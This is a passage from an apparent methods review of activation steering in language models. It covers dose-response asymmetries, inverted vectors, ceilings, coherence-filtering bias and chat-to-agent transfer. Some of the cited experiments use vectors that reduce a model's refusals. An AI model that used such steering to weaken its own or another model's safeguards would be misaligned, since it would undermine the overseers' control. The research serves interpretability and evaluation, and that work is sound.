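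They asked models from five families to make choices such as whether to save a group of young people or a group of old people. They repeated each question with a cue that favoured one group, usually a single sentence, and again with a matching cue that favoured the other. Let r₀(A) be the odds of choosing A without a cue, and r_A(A) the odds with a cue that favours A. The steerability towards A is

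s(A) = log r_A(A) − log r₀(A)

and s(B) is the same for B. The normalised asymmetry is

N = [s(B) − s(A)] / (|s(A)| + |s(B)| + 0.01)

The 0.01 keeps N from becoming large when neither cue has much effect. N is close to 0 when the two cues work equally well, close to 1 when only the cue for B works, and close to −1 when only the cue for A works.

In one worked example, a model saves the young 60% of the time without a cue, 80% with a cue for the young and 55% with a cue for the old. The cue for the young shifts the log-odds by s(young) = log 4 − log 1.5 = 0.98, while s(old) is 0.20. With the old as B, N is about −0.65, so the model is much easier to push towards the young than towards the old.

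We can apply the measure to steering by treating a dose of +α as the cue for B and a dose of −α as the cue for A. The numerator, s(B) − s(A), is then twice the even part of the log-odds response. If both doses work as intended, |s(A)| + |s(B)| is twice the odd part, so N is roughly the even part divided by the odd part. However, N does not distinguish a dose that has no effect from one that backfires. With s(B) = 1, N is about 0.99 whether s(A) is 0 or −1. Experimenters should therefore report s(A) and s(B) as well.

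Blandfort and colleagues found that the baseline left much of the asymmetry unexplained. They tested models on the life-saving dilemmas, a test of social bias called BBQ, and everyday moral dilemmas. Where models had no detectable baseline preference, they still responded unequally to the two cues in about 40% of conditions in the first two sets and about 9% in the everyday dilemmas. Across all conditions, the strength of the baseline preference explained only about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. On BBQ, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them, while in the life-saving dilemmas they were easier to push further in the same direction.

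Some cues backfired, with 18% of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving dilemmas and 11% on BBQ going against the cue. When models wrote out their reasoning, these backfires often came with comments about fairness or discrimination. A steering vector contains no text for the model to react to in this way, so Blandfort and colleagues' results are not direct evidence about value directions. But they show that opposite pushes can produce unequal responses even when the baseline is 50% and the responses are measured in log-odds.

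### Good and bad news at different depths

If a model processes good and bad outcomes in different layers, a vector added at one layer may affect one kind of outcome more than the other. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, looked for this separation between layers in three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each test used three versions of a message. In one example, the writer said they had been accepted to a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it.

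Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral version, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version, and measured how its next-word predictions changed. The score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The replacement had its largest effect between 53% and 66% of the way through the network for good news, and between 14% and 27% for bad news.

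Venkatesh then built a good-news vector at the later depth and added or subtracted it on 50 neutral prompts. At a dose of +10, 92% to 100% of the prompts moved towards the positive words, depending on the model, and at −10, 70% to 84% moved the other way. A separate bad-news vector, added at the earlier depth, had a strongly inverted effect in the Llama model and produced a weak, fairly flat response in the two Qwen models.

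These results could arise because the model processes good and bad news at different depths. By the layer where Venkatesh subtracted the good-news vector, the model may already have done most of its processing of bad news, so subtraction could make a reply less warm without making it sympathetic. The word lists cannot distinguish a flat reply from a sympathetic one. "Sorry" is the only clearly negative word among the six in the second list, so a flat reply would also count as a move towards bad news. The percentages also show only how many prompts had replies that moved, not how far the replies moved.

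The bad-news vector may have failed because Venkatesh added it early in the network. In the experiments of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering at early layers often gave erratic curves, even for concepts unrelated to bad news. Venkatesh also used the same raw doses at both depths, and activations often have smaller norms in early layers, so a dose of 10 may have been a much larger disturbance there. Adding both vectors at every layer, with doses proportional to the activation norm, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of good or bad content.

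Venkatesh acknowledges a simpler explanation for the early peak. Words such as "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive, so a model may need little context to recognise them. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) offers some support for this. In six Gemma 2 models, vectors built only from the fixed embeddings of individual tokens, before any layer had run, correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

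Hollowell also found that an emotion's word becomes recoverable from its vector later in larger models. In models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, projecting the vector onto the vocabulary typically ranked the word in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens from the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, this did not happen until halfway through the network. Words for positive emotions were easier to recover than words for negative ones in early layers, and harder in late layers. This test measures which words a vector points to, not which layers the model relies on, so it does not contradict Venkatesh's result, but it makes "negative first" doubtful as a general rule.

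Strengthening something useful in a model may also work better than weakening something unhelpful. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compares the two approaches on a Llama 2 chat model. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.8% with strengthening and to 71.6% with weakening. On two other tests, the gaps between the approaches were about 2 points and 0.2 points. The proposed reason is that models change their predictions mainly by promoting likely words, not by suppressing unlikely ones. However, the strengthened units were different from the weakened ones, so the comparison does not show the effect of reversing the sign of a single vector.

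### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

If texts about honesty score highly along a vector, experimenters usually assume that adding the vector will make the model more honest. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found many vectors that have the opposite effect, which they call inverted-steering vectors.

They looked for these vectors in attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token position to another. They studied five concepts (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness) in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each head, they calculated the mean difference between its outputs for answers that showed the concept and answers that did not. They kept the vectors that separated the two kinds of answer well, usually with an AUC of at least 0.85. The AUC is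 the probability that a random answer with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random one without it.

Torop and colleagues then steered each remaining head at more than 40 positive and negative doses. They discarded doses that produced more invalid answers than usual or made the model choose the same option more than 80% of the time. A vector counted as inverted if the concept became consistently weaker as the dose rose. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected the three inverted vectors with the largest effects and three regular ones for comparison. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, yet every increase in dose made the model less inclined to seek wealth.

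Selecting the strongest vectors shows that they exist, not how common they are. To find that out, Torop and colleagues counted all the strong vectors in Gemma 3 12B, both in individual heads and in the residual stream after each layer:

| Location | Vectors tested | Inverted | Regular | Inverted, effect of 0.5 or more | Regular, effect of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 95 | 21 | 32 |
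| Residual stream | 91 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 |

The effect is the change in the multiple-choice score between the best negative dose and the best positive one. The first two counts include effects of 0.1 or more. Inverted vectors were almost as common as regular ones in the heads, but they were rare and weak in the residual stream, where most tests of value directions take place. Their largest effect there was 0.25. The count covers only one model, so other models may differ.

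Torop and colleagues traced what happened in later heads that also detect the concept. Adding any vector to a head's output raises that output's own projection on the vector, so the steered head always looks as though the concept is present. With a regular vector, the later heads also moved towards the concept. With an inverted one, they moved away from it, as if the concept were absent. For each later head, Torop and colleagues measured the following quantity before the model wrote anything:

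κ(α) = (average change in the later head's projection on its own concept vector) / (standard deviation of that projection without steering)

They took the slope of κ against the dose and averaged it over the later heads. The sign of this average correctly classified 82% of the 90 selected vectors as regular or inverted. They then modified a method that steers many heads at once by reversing the dose for any head with a negative average, which improved the results in 27 of 30 tests.

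Torop and colleagues treat the pattern in the later heads as evidence of inversion, not an explanation for it. One possible explanation is that the model uses these heads to suppress a concept. Such a head would be most active when the concept is present, but strengthening it would weaken the concept, much as an air conditioner runs hardest on hot days but cools the room when turned up. Nobody has tested this for these vectors.

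Inversion reverses the effects of positive and negative doses, but does not by itself make either one stronger. An experimenter who tests only positive doses, or who assumes that a negative dose must suppress the concept, might wrongly conclude that a vector does not affect honesty when subtracting it would make the model more honest.

### Adding and subtracting mathematical concepts

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (November 2026), Gangloff tested both signs over a range of doses wide enough to show where reversing the sign is no longer meaningful. Gangloff used two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and built vectors for mathematical concepts such as groups, rings and graphs. Each vector was the average activation at the end of texts about one concept minus the average over all the concepts.

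The main test used twelve pairs of concepts in which one includes the other, as rings include fields. While the model wrote about the narrower concept, Gangloff added or subtracted the vector for the broader one, at doses of up to twice the typical activation norm. Gangloff then ran the finished text back through the model without steering and measured its projection on the concept vector, which kept the added vector itself out of the measurement.

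The readout followed the sign of the dose only within a narrow range:

| Dose, as a fraction of the activation norm | Readout of the steered concept | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 (32B), or below 0.24 to 0.36 (7B) | Little or no change | Coherent |
| From there to 0.55 | Rises with addition, falls with subtraction | Increasingly degraded, sooner in the 7B model |
| 1.3 and above | Jumps with subtraction, falls or barely rises with addition | Incoherent |

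At doses of 1.3 and above, subtracting a concept's vector raised the concept's own readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding the vector changed it by −12 to +3. Subtraction also raised the readouts of other concepts, and more than 60 of the 136 concepts rose further than the one Gangloff had subtracted. The text had turned into stray punctuation under subtraction and strings of words such as "so" and "therefore" under addition. An experimenter who tested only these large doses might wrongly conclude that the vector was inverted and far stronger in one direction. Torop and colleagues avoided this mistake by discarding the doses that degraded the answers.

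Within the useful range, the sign that looked stronger depended on the readout. In the 7B model at a dose of 0.36, subtraction lowered one readout by 0.20 standard deviations, but addition raised it by only 0.05. In a separate set of texts from the same model at the same dose, addition raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.69 per 100 words, but subtraction lowered it only to 0.43.

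Subtraction seemed to work better on a third measure, in which a language model compared steered and unsteered texts. This judge rated texts as less about the concept after subtraction (−0.18) but detected no change after addition. However, random directions scored −0.11, so much of the apparent removal came from general disturbance. The judge was also poor at recognising additions. When Gangloff inserted real sentences about the broader concept that did not name it, the judge rated the text as less about that concept, almost as it did for unrelated sentences.

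Gangloff suggests that the effects were weak because the vector that detects a mathematical concept is nearly perpendicular to the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the two are several times better aligned. The small overlap explains why the effects were weak but not why they were unequal, since it should weaken the effects of small positive and negative doses equally.

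The starting text may explain some of the difference between the two signs. A text about fields already has a lot to do with rings, so subtraction has something to remove and addition has less to add. The clamping results fit this explanation. Setting the projection to zero suppressed the concept more cleanly than subtraction did, while raising it to 1–1.5 times its natural level did not strengthen the concept. Addition also raised the readout more on unrelated prompts, such as a question about the number of seconds in a week. In the 32B model at a dose of 0.36, the readout rose by 0.35 standard deviations on those prompts, compared with 0.20 on texts about the narrower concept.

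### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful control is to repeat the test at several baselines. Suppose one vector changes the log-odds by +2 and −2 at opposite doses, while another changes them by +1 and −2, so that its negative dose really is stronger. The changes in probability, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Baseline | Equal vector, positive dose | Equal vector, negative dose | Unequal vector, positive dose | Unequal vector, negative dose |
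|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35.1 | −8.5 | +13.2 | −8.5 |
| 50% | +38.1 | −38.1 | +23.1 | −38.1 |
| 90% | +8.5 | −35.1 | +6.1 | −35.1 |

With the equal vector, the positive dose looks stronger at 10% and the negative dose looks stronger at 90%. With the unequal vector, the negative dose looks stronger at 50%, but the positive dose looks stronger at 10% even though it is actually weaker. Converting the results to log-odds gives the correct comparison in every row.

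If an inequality remains in log-odds at all three baselines, something beyond the shape of the probability scale is responsible. What an experimenter can infer then depends on the pattern:

| Pattern at doses where the text is coherent | What it supports | Control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| One sign is stronger at one layer only | The model processes the two sides at different depths | Steer with separate good-minus-neutral and bad-minus-neutral vectors at every layer |
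| Both signs work backwards | The vector detects the concept but suppresses it | Reverse the vector on new prompts and measure its effect on later heads |
| Both signs move the readout the same way | General disturbance, or a shift to other answers | Steer with random vectors of the same length, with both signs |
| Subtraction works only where the concept is already present | There is little to remove elsewhere | Clamp the projection to zero in texts with and without the concept |
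| One sign has no effect even at a 50% baseline | An internal limit, or a one-sided feature | Change the starting level with a prompt, then repeat both doses |

The harmless tasks in Gemma belong in the last row, because their baseline near 50% left room for a positive dose to raise the choice rate. Gilg and colleagues suspect that the model had reached a limit. To test this, an experimenter could tell Gemma that it hates the subject of one task, choose a second task that Gemma then picks equally often, and steer the first task with both signs. If the model was at a limit before, the positive dose should now raise the choice rate. If the vector can only make tasks less attractive, the positive dose should still have no effect.

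## What do a straight line and a plateau reveal?

If a value direction acts linearly, every unit of dose adds the same amount to the log-odds. Most steering studies plot something else, such as an average rating or a judge's score over many prompts. A straight line or a plateau in such a plot may come from the rating scale or the averaging rather than the model, and experimenters need further measurements to tell which.

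### Ten human values on a six-point scale

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They steered language models towards ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found across cultures, including benevolence, power and tradition. For each value, they built two vectors from the model's answers to real users' questions. The "intrinsic" vector comes from answers written without special instructions, and the "prompted" vector from answers written after a system prompt told the model to prioritise the value. To build each vector, they had another model sort the answers by whether they expressed the value, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

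Han and colleagues measured the effect by having the steered model fill in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar they are to the respondent. The six possible answers score from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6. On Qwen2.5-7B, they tried doses of 1 to 10 times the vector at different layers and report that the effect grew linearly with the dose.

That line cannot have covered the whole range. At a dose of 5, the prompted vector raised the average score from 2.92 to 5.76, about 0.57 points per unit of dose. At that rate, the score would pass the maximum of 6 at a dose of about 5.4 and reach 8.6 at a dose of 10. For their main tests on this model, Han and colleagues used a dose of 4, the largest that lowered its MMLU score by less than 5 points.

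The linear range was shorter in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the dose of the intrinsic vector from 2 to 4 increased its effect only from 1.22 to 1.54 points in English, and in Chinese it turned a gain of 1.20 points into a loss of 0.29. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same doubling cut the effect in English from 0.80 points to 0.23. All of these doses were positive, so the questionnaire results do not show whether subtracting a vector would lower the scores along the same line.

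On this scale, a linear code predicts a curve rather than a straight line, because equal steps in dose have smaller and smaller effects as the average rating approaches 6. Suppose each unit of dose α adds k to the log-odds of every answer over the one below it, and the model starts out equally likely to give any of the six answers. As kα rises from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average rating goes from 3.5 to 4.8, 5.4 and 5.7. If the scores for a single question rose in a straight line almost to the top of the scale, that would count against a simple linear code. But Han and colleagues averaged over many questions, which can straighten a curve.

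The straight line is also weak evidence about which direction the model uses. The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value overlap only partly, yet both gave rising lines. When Han and colleagues removed the prompted vector's component along the intrinsic one, the remainder still raised Qwen's scores by an average of 1.62 points across five languages, compared with 2.21 for the whole vector. Some of that remainder may have more to do with following instructions than with values. The differences between the prompted and intrinsic vectors point in similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of about 0.48, and adding their mean also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations.

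### How a hundred steps can make a line

Averages can be straight even when nothing in them changes gradually. Imagine 100 prompts that each offer the same kind of choice. On every prompt the model switches abruptly from one option to the other at some dose, and these thresholds are spread evenly between −5 and +5. The share of prompts on which the model picks the steered option is then

F(α) = (α + 5)/10

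for doses in that range. It rises from 0% at −5 to 50% at 0 and 100% at +5, and each unit of dose adds exactly 10 percentage points. The plot is a perfect line made of 100 steps.

In general, the slope of the average at any dose is the density of thresholds at that dose. If most thresholds lie near zero, the average is S-shaped. Pharmacologists have long distinguished graded responses, such as how far a muscle contracts, from all-or-nothing ones, such as whether an animal falls asleep. For all-or-nothing responses, the group's curve shows how the animals differ in sensitivity, and no single animal follows it.

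Abrupt switches are compatible with a linear code. If the log-odds on prompt i at dose α are bᵢ + kα and the model always gives its likelier answer, it switches when the log-odds cross zero, at α = −bᵢ/k. Prompts with different starting preferences therefore switch at different doses, even though the dose shifts the log-odds equally on all of them. An even spread of starting preferences produces the straight line. A model in which the dose did nothing until it passed an internal threshold, and then changed the log-odds all at once, could produce the same line.

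To distinguish a linear code from an internal threshold, an experimenter can plot the log-odds for each prompt separately. A linear code produces straight lines with the same slope, while an internal threshold produces a jump in each prompt's plot. When only ratings are available, their variance can help. An average of 3.5 on the six-point questionnaire could come from equal numbers of 3s and 4s, with a variance of 0.25, or from equal numbers of 1s and 6s, with a variance of 6.25. If each answer changes gradually, the variance at intermediate doses should be closer to 0.25.

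### What a fitted slope measures

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured steerability, the slope of the best-fit line, for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards. The model was Llama 2-7B-Chat, and each steering vector was the mean difference over 250 pairs of answers. The readout was the log-odds of the answer showing the behaviour over the other answer, so it had no ceiling at 100%.

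Braun averaged the log-odds over 500 test questions at seven doses λ between −1.5 and 1.5. Because the doses are symmetric, the slope is

S = Σ λ m̄(λ) / Σ λ²

where m̄(λ) is the average at dose λ. The sum of the squared doses is 7, and the two outermost doses account for 4.5 of it, so they largely determine the result. Take a vector that has no effect between −1 and +1 but changes the readout by −3 at −1.5 and by +3 at +1.5. Its slope is 9/7, or about 1.3, the same as for a vector whose effect grows steadily to 1.9 at the largest dose. The slope measures how much a vector does over the tested range. It assumes a line and does not test for one.

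It also averages over prompts that respond in opposite ways. On about a third of Braun's test questions, adding the vector made the answer that shows the behaviour less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set of questions. If two thirds of prompts have a slope of +2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average can be a straight line with a slope of +1, even though no prompt has that slope. A question counts toward the share however small the drop, so a share of 50% could mean strong opposing effects or almost no effect. The distribution of slopes across questions would distinguish the two.

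Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict steerability. One is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the activations for the two answers to question i, s the average of these differences, and θᵢ the angle between Δᵢ and s. The length of the vector is then

‖s‖ = average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

When the differences point in many directions, they cancel out and s is short. For the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as s, so the average cosine was around 0.5. For the least steerable sets, it was more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below about 0.25.

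The other predictor is how cleanly the two kinds of answer separate along the vector. Braun measured this by the distance between their averages divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two groups, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Both predictors correlated with higher slopes and with fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction captures the behaviour well. The evidence covers one layer of one 2023 model, but it suggests checking the agreement between pairs before interpreting a weak response. A shallow slope may mean that the model responds weakly to a value, or that the vector averages several unrelated directions.

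A steep slope does not identify the direction either. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The average cosine between two kinds was as low as 0.07, so some vectors were nearly perpendicular, but their average effects were similar.

### Why a curve levels off

A curve can stop rising because the readout has no room left, because something inside the model has reached a limit, or because the output has stopped making sense. The following invented results show how the three cases differ when an experimenter records more than the share of answers that pick the steered option:

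| Dose | Readout at its limit: probability (log-odds) | Limit inside the model: probability (log-odds) | Breakdown: share of all answers that pick the option (share that are coherent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% (2) | 88% (2) | 88% (99%) |
| 2 | 98% (4) | 95% (3) | 93% (95%) |
| 3 | 99.8% (6) | 95% (3) | 70% (71%) |
| 4 | 99.97% (8) | 95% (3) | 30% (30%) |

When a probability flattens because the readout is at its limit, the log-odds keep rising. Questionnaires and judges' scores also have a limit, since a model that already gives every answer a 6 cannot rate anything higher. Han and colleagues found that steering raised values less when their scores were already high, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones, which they attribute to a ceiling.

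A ceiling is plausible, but part of the correlation would arise without one. The gain is the steered score minus the starting score, so any error in the starting score shifts the gain in the opposite direction. A value that scores half a point too high by chance before steering will appear to gain half a point too little. Researchers could remove this effect by measuring the starting score twice, on separate questions, and using one measurement to calculate the gain and the other to predict it.

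If the log-odds themselves level off while the text is still coherent, the limit lies inside the model. Normalisation produces such a limit for any vector at very large doses, so only a plateau at modest doses is evidence about a particular value. Even then, either the value's encoding or a later stage that turns the value into a choice may have reached its maximum. A second behaviour that depends on the same direction can help tell these apart. If a model's choices stop changing at a dose of 2 but its stated enthusiasm for the task keeps growing up to a dose of 4, the encoding can't have reached its limit at 2.

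### Fifty behaviours that rise and fall

Breakdown is recognisable because the response usually peaks and then falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included punctuation habits, personality traits, deception and impressions of scientists such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

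Trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate doses, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest doses. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, kept improving with stronger steering. This makes sense, because a judge can still recognise double spacing in meaningless text but can hardly recognise conscientiousness there.

The peak therefore marks the point where the loss of readable text begins to outweigh the gain in the trait. It does not show that the model's representation of the trait weakens beyond that dose. If an experimenter fitted a saturating curve to the results from doses below the peak, the apparent maximum would partly depend on how quickly the text becomes unreadable.

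The dose at which performance peaks also depends on how many examples were used to build the vector. Bas and Novak found that vectors for a vegan character performed best at small coefficients when built from few examples, but kept improving at larger coefficients when built from more. An average over few examples contains more noise, so more of each push goes in irrelevant directions. But Bas and Novak also report that the difference between the positive and negative activations shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the same coefficient gives a smaller push. Some of the shift in the peak may therefore come from measuring dose by coefficient. Repeating the comparison with doses stated as fractions of the activation norm would separate the two explanations.

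The rise and fall may also explain why Bas and Novak's results appear to conflict with Braun's. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the trait appeared after steering (r = −0.05). However, they did not divide the separation by the spread within each group, as d′ does. A gap of 10 between groups that each have a standard deviation of 10 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a d′ of 4. They also measured an average trait score, which reflects both the model's starting level and any loss of coherence. Braun's slope covers a narrow range of doses and doesn't depend on the starting level.

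### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

A dose-response curve also depends on the setting. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) applied the same vectors to the same models in an ordinary chat and in an agent format, where the model reasons in steps and calls tools. Some vectors made the models refuse requests more often, and others less often. Refusal is narrower than a value, but the same questions about transfer arise for any vector built in one setting and used in another.

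Many studies compare settings by a gain ratio, the effect in one divided by the effect in the other at a chosen dose. Pinto shows that this ratio cannot separate a change in potency from a change in efficacy. A simple example makes the problem clear. Two Hill curves have the same maximum of 100 and a Hill coefficient of 2, but the EC₅₀ is 20 in the chat and 10 in the agent:

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Gain ratio |
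|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 20.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 80.0 | 94.1 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 94.1 | 98.5 | 1.05 |

The vector is exactly twice as potent in the agent at every dose and equally effective in both settings. But an experimenter who measured only at a dose of 10 might report that the agent format makes the model 2.5 times as steerable, and one who measured only at 80 might report that it makes no difference.

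Pinto therefore tested a range of doses in both settings, fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to each and compared the midpoints. The following six comparisons passed Pinto's checks. The units of dose differ between models, so only the ratio of the midpoints is comparable from row to row:

| Model and effect of the vector | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent midpoint as a share of chat midpoint | Range of gain ratios |
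|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | Not calculated |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% | 0.87 to 2.61 |

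In all five comparisons with gain ratios, the vector had a larger effect in the agent at some doses and a smaller effect at others. Two comparisons can have nearly the same ratio even when their midpoints move in opposite directions. Llama needed larger doses in the agent, and its ratio was 1.00 at a dose of 9. Qwen2.5-7B with the vector for more refusals needed smaller doses in the agent, and its ratio was 1.04 at a dose of 53. The ratio is always close to 1 near the top of two curves with the same maximum.

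A sideways shift alone would keep the ratio on one side of 1, as in the invented example. The measured ratios cross 1, so the curves must also differ in some other way, perhaps in steepness or in how often the model refuses without steering. Pinto's tests support this. In all five comparisons, a sideways shift described the difference between settings better than vertical stretching did, but in three of them the size of the shift changed along the curve.

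In the six comparisons, the fitted plateaus in the two settings differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks like a change in potency with no change in efficacy, but Pinto declines to draw that conclusion because the readout would hide any difference in efficacy. When a vector reduces refusals, the refusal rate cannot fall below zero, and both settings can reach zero even if the model's internal responses differ.

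The cause of the shifts is still unknown, and two simple explanations do not fit well. The first is that activations were shorter in the agent, at 86% to 91% of their length in the chat in the five comparisons where Pinto measured them, so the same raw dose was a relatively larger push. That alone would lower the midpoint by 9% to 14% in every model, but most of the observed falls were between 31% and 64%, and Llama's midpoint rose. The second is that the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked. Removing such an instruction should make refusals easier to increase and harder to reduce, but vectors that reduced refusals also became more potent in the agent. For now, a dose calibrated on questionnaires or single choices may be too large or too small when the model works as an agent.

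### When broken answers disappear from the data

One large upward shift in Pinto's data was an artefact. With the vector that made OLMo-2-7B refuse more often, the midpoint seemed to rise from 16.7 in the chat to 37.1 in the agent. In the agent, refusals made up nearly 100% of coherent answers at a dose of 30 and almost none at 43, but only 23% of answers were coherent at 30 and 1% at 43.

Pinto's procedure discards incoherent answers before fitting the curve. At a dose of 43, all 200 chat answers were discarded, so the chat curve has no point at that dose. Only two agent answers were kept, and neither was a refusal. The program could not estimate the uncertainty from so few answers, so it used the smallest value it allowed, which gave this point the greatest weight in the fit. The fitted agent curve therefore sloped downwards, with its midpoint between the last two doses. But refusals first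 passed 50% at a dose about 3.6 units lower in the agent than in the chat. Pinto excluded this comparison and treats neither figure as a valid estimate of the shift.

Discarding incoherent answers seems harmless, since nobody can tell what a string of punctuation prefers. The difficulty is that the dose itself causes the incoherence. The surviving answers at a high dose therefore come from a different mix of prompts than the answers at a low dose. Imagine a dose that has no effect on a model's choices but breaks 40 of the 50 answers to one kind of prompt:

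| | Sturdy prompts that pick the option | Fragile prompts that pick the option | All coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Large dose | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The choice rate appears to rise by 20 percentage points, although no choice has changed. If a negative dose breaks the same prompts, it produces the same rise, and the bias is entirely in the even part of the response. If only the positive dose breaks them, half the rise falls in the odd part and looks like an effect of the value direction.

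Filtering out incoherent answers can also make a breakdown look like a plateau. In the invented breakdown case from the earlier table, the share of all answers that pick the option falls from 93% to 30% between doses of 2 and 4, while the share among coherent answers rises from 98% to 100%. A reader who saw only the filtered curve would mistake the breakdown for ordinary saturation.

Bas and Novak treated refusals and answers without a reliable score as missing, and Jiang and colleagues counted only valid outputs in a check on their confidence vector, so the same bias could affect their curves. The size of the bias depends on how many answers each study excluded at each dose and whether the prompts behind those answers differed from the rest.

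Excluding unreliable experiments can create a similar bias between models. A model that needs larger doses in the agent is more likely to break down before it reaches its midpoint, and so be excluded. Pinto calculates that this screening makes upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so finding only one clear upward shift does not show that such shifts are rare. That shift, in Llama, is also less certain than the others, because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto left out the doses beyond the limit for reliable readings.

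Experimenters can avoid most of this by reporting three outcomes at each dose: the share of all answers that pick the option, the share that do not, and the share that are incoherent. These shares also put bounds on what the choice rate would have been if every answer had been coherent. For the large dose in the example, it would have been between 42%, if none of the 40 incoherent answers had picked the option, and 82%, if all of them had. For OLMo at a dose of 30, the refusal rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 100%, so we can learn very little from the apparent plateau near 100%.

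An experimenter can keep the mix of prompts the same across the remaining doses by removing a dose for every prompt, as Han and colleagues did by limiting the loss on MMLU, and then counting every answer. Another solution is to compare only prompts that get coherent answers at every dose. Medical researchers can seldom do this when a treatment affects who survives, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without it, but a language model can answer the same prompt at every dose. In the example, 60 prompts still get coherent answers at the large dose. The model picks the option on 42 of them with or without steering, so the false effect disappears. This result applies only to those 60 prompts, and the vector may act most strongly on the prompts that no longer get coherent answers.

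## Does the dose move one value or something broader?

A vector built to represent benevolence may have little to do with benevolence, even if it raises a model's benevolence score in a straight line at positive doses and lowers it along the same line at negative ones. On the questionnaire that Han and colleagues used, a vector that made the model answer that it resembled every person described would raise its power score as much as its benevolence score.

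An apparent change in a value can also come from a change in tone, confidence or refusal. Steering along the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found raised and lowered a model's stated confidence, but it didn't make the model choose the steered option more often. At large doses, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector changed how willing Gemma was to work at all. To find out what a vector changes, an experimenter has to measure things it shouldn't affect.

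### A repair that changed only the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested a vector this way on a logic task. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model nearly always answered that it followed. This was correct for "Bob is a friend of Alice" after "Alice is a friend of Bob", but the model missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob".

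They built a vector from the difference between the model's average activations when it succeeded and when it failed. Adding this vector near the end of the network made the model recognise every contradiction. They also applied it to 500 cases in which the second statement followed from the first. Accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model called 298 of them contradictions.

The vector pushed the model towards one label without improving its reasoning. Nearly all of the model's successes had one label and nearly all of its failures had the other, so the two groups differed mostly in their labels. Adding a constant to the favored label's score gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Steering only the token where the model wrote its verdict produced the full effect, while steering only the reasoning before it had no effect.

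A value vector can likewise pick up the label "yes" if the answers that express the value usually say "yes". Researchers can check a benevolence vector for this by steering on questions where the benevolent answer is "no" and on questions unrelated to benevolence.

### One dose, many readouts

The general design is to vary the dose of one vector and measure many readouts. Let M_ij be the slope of readout j against the dose of vector i. Each vector then has a row of slopes, including one for the value it is supposed to represent. If the vector moves only that value, the other slopes in the row are close to zero. If it moves something broader, such as tone, many of the slopes are large, and the rows for other vectors may be similar.

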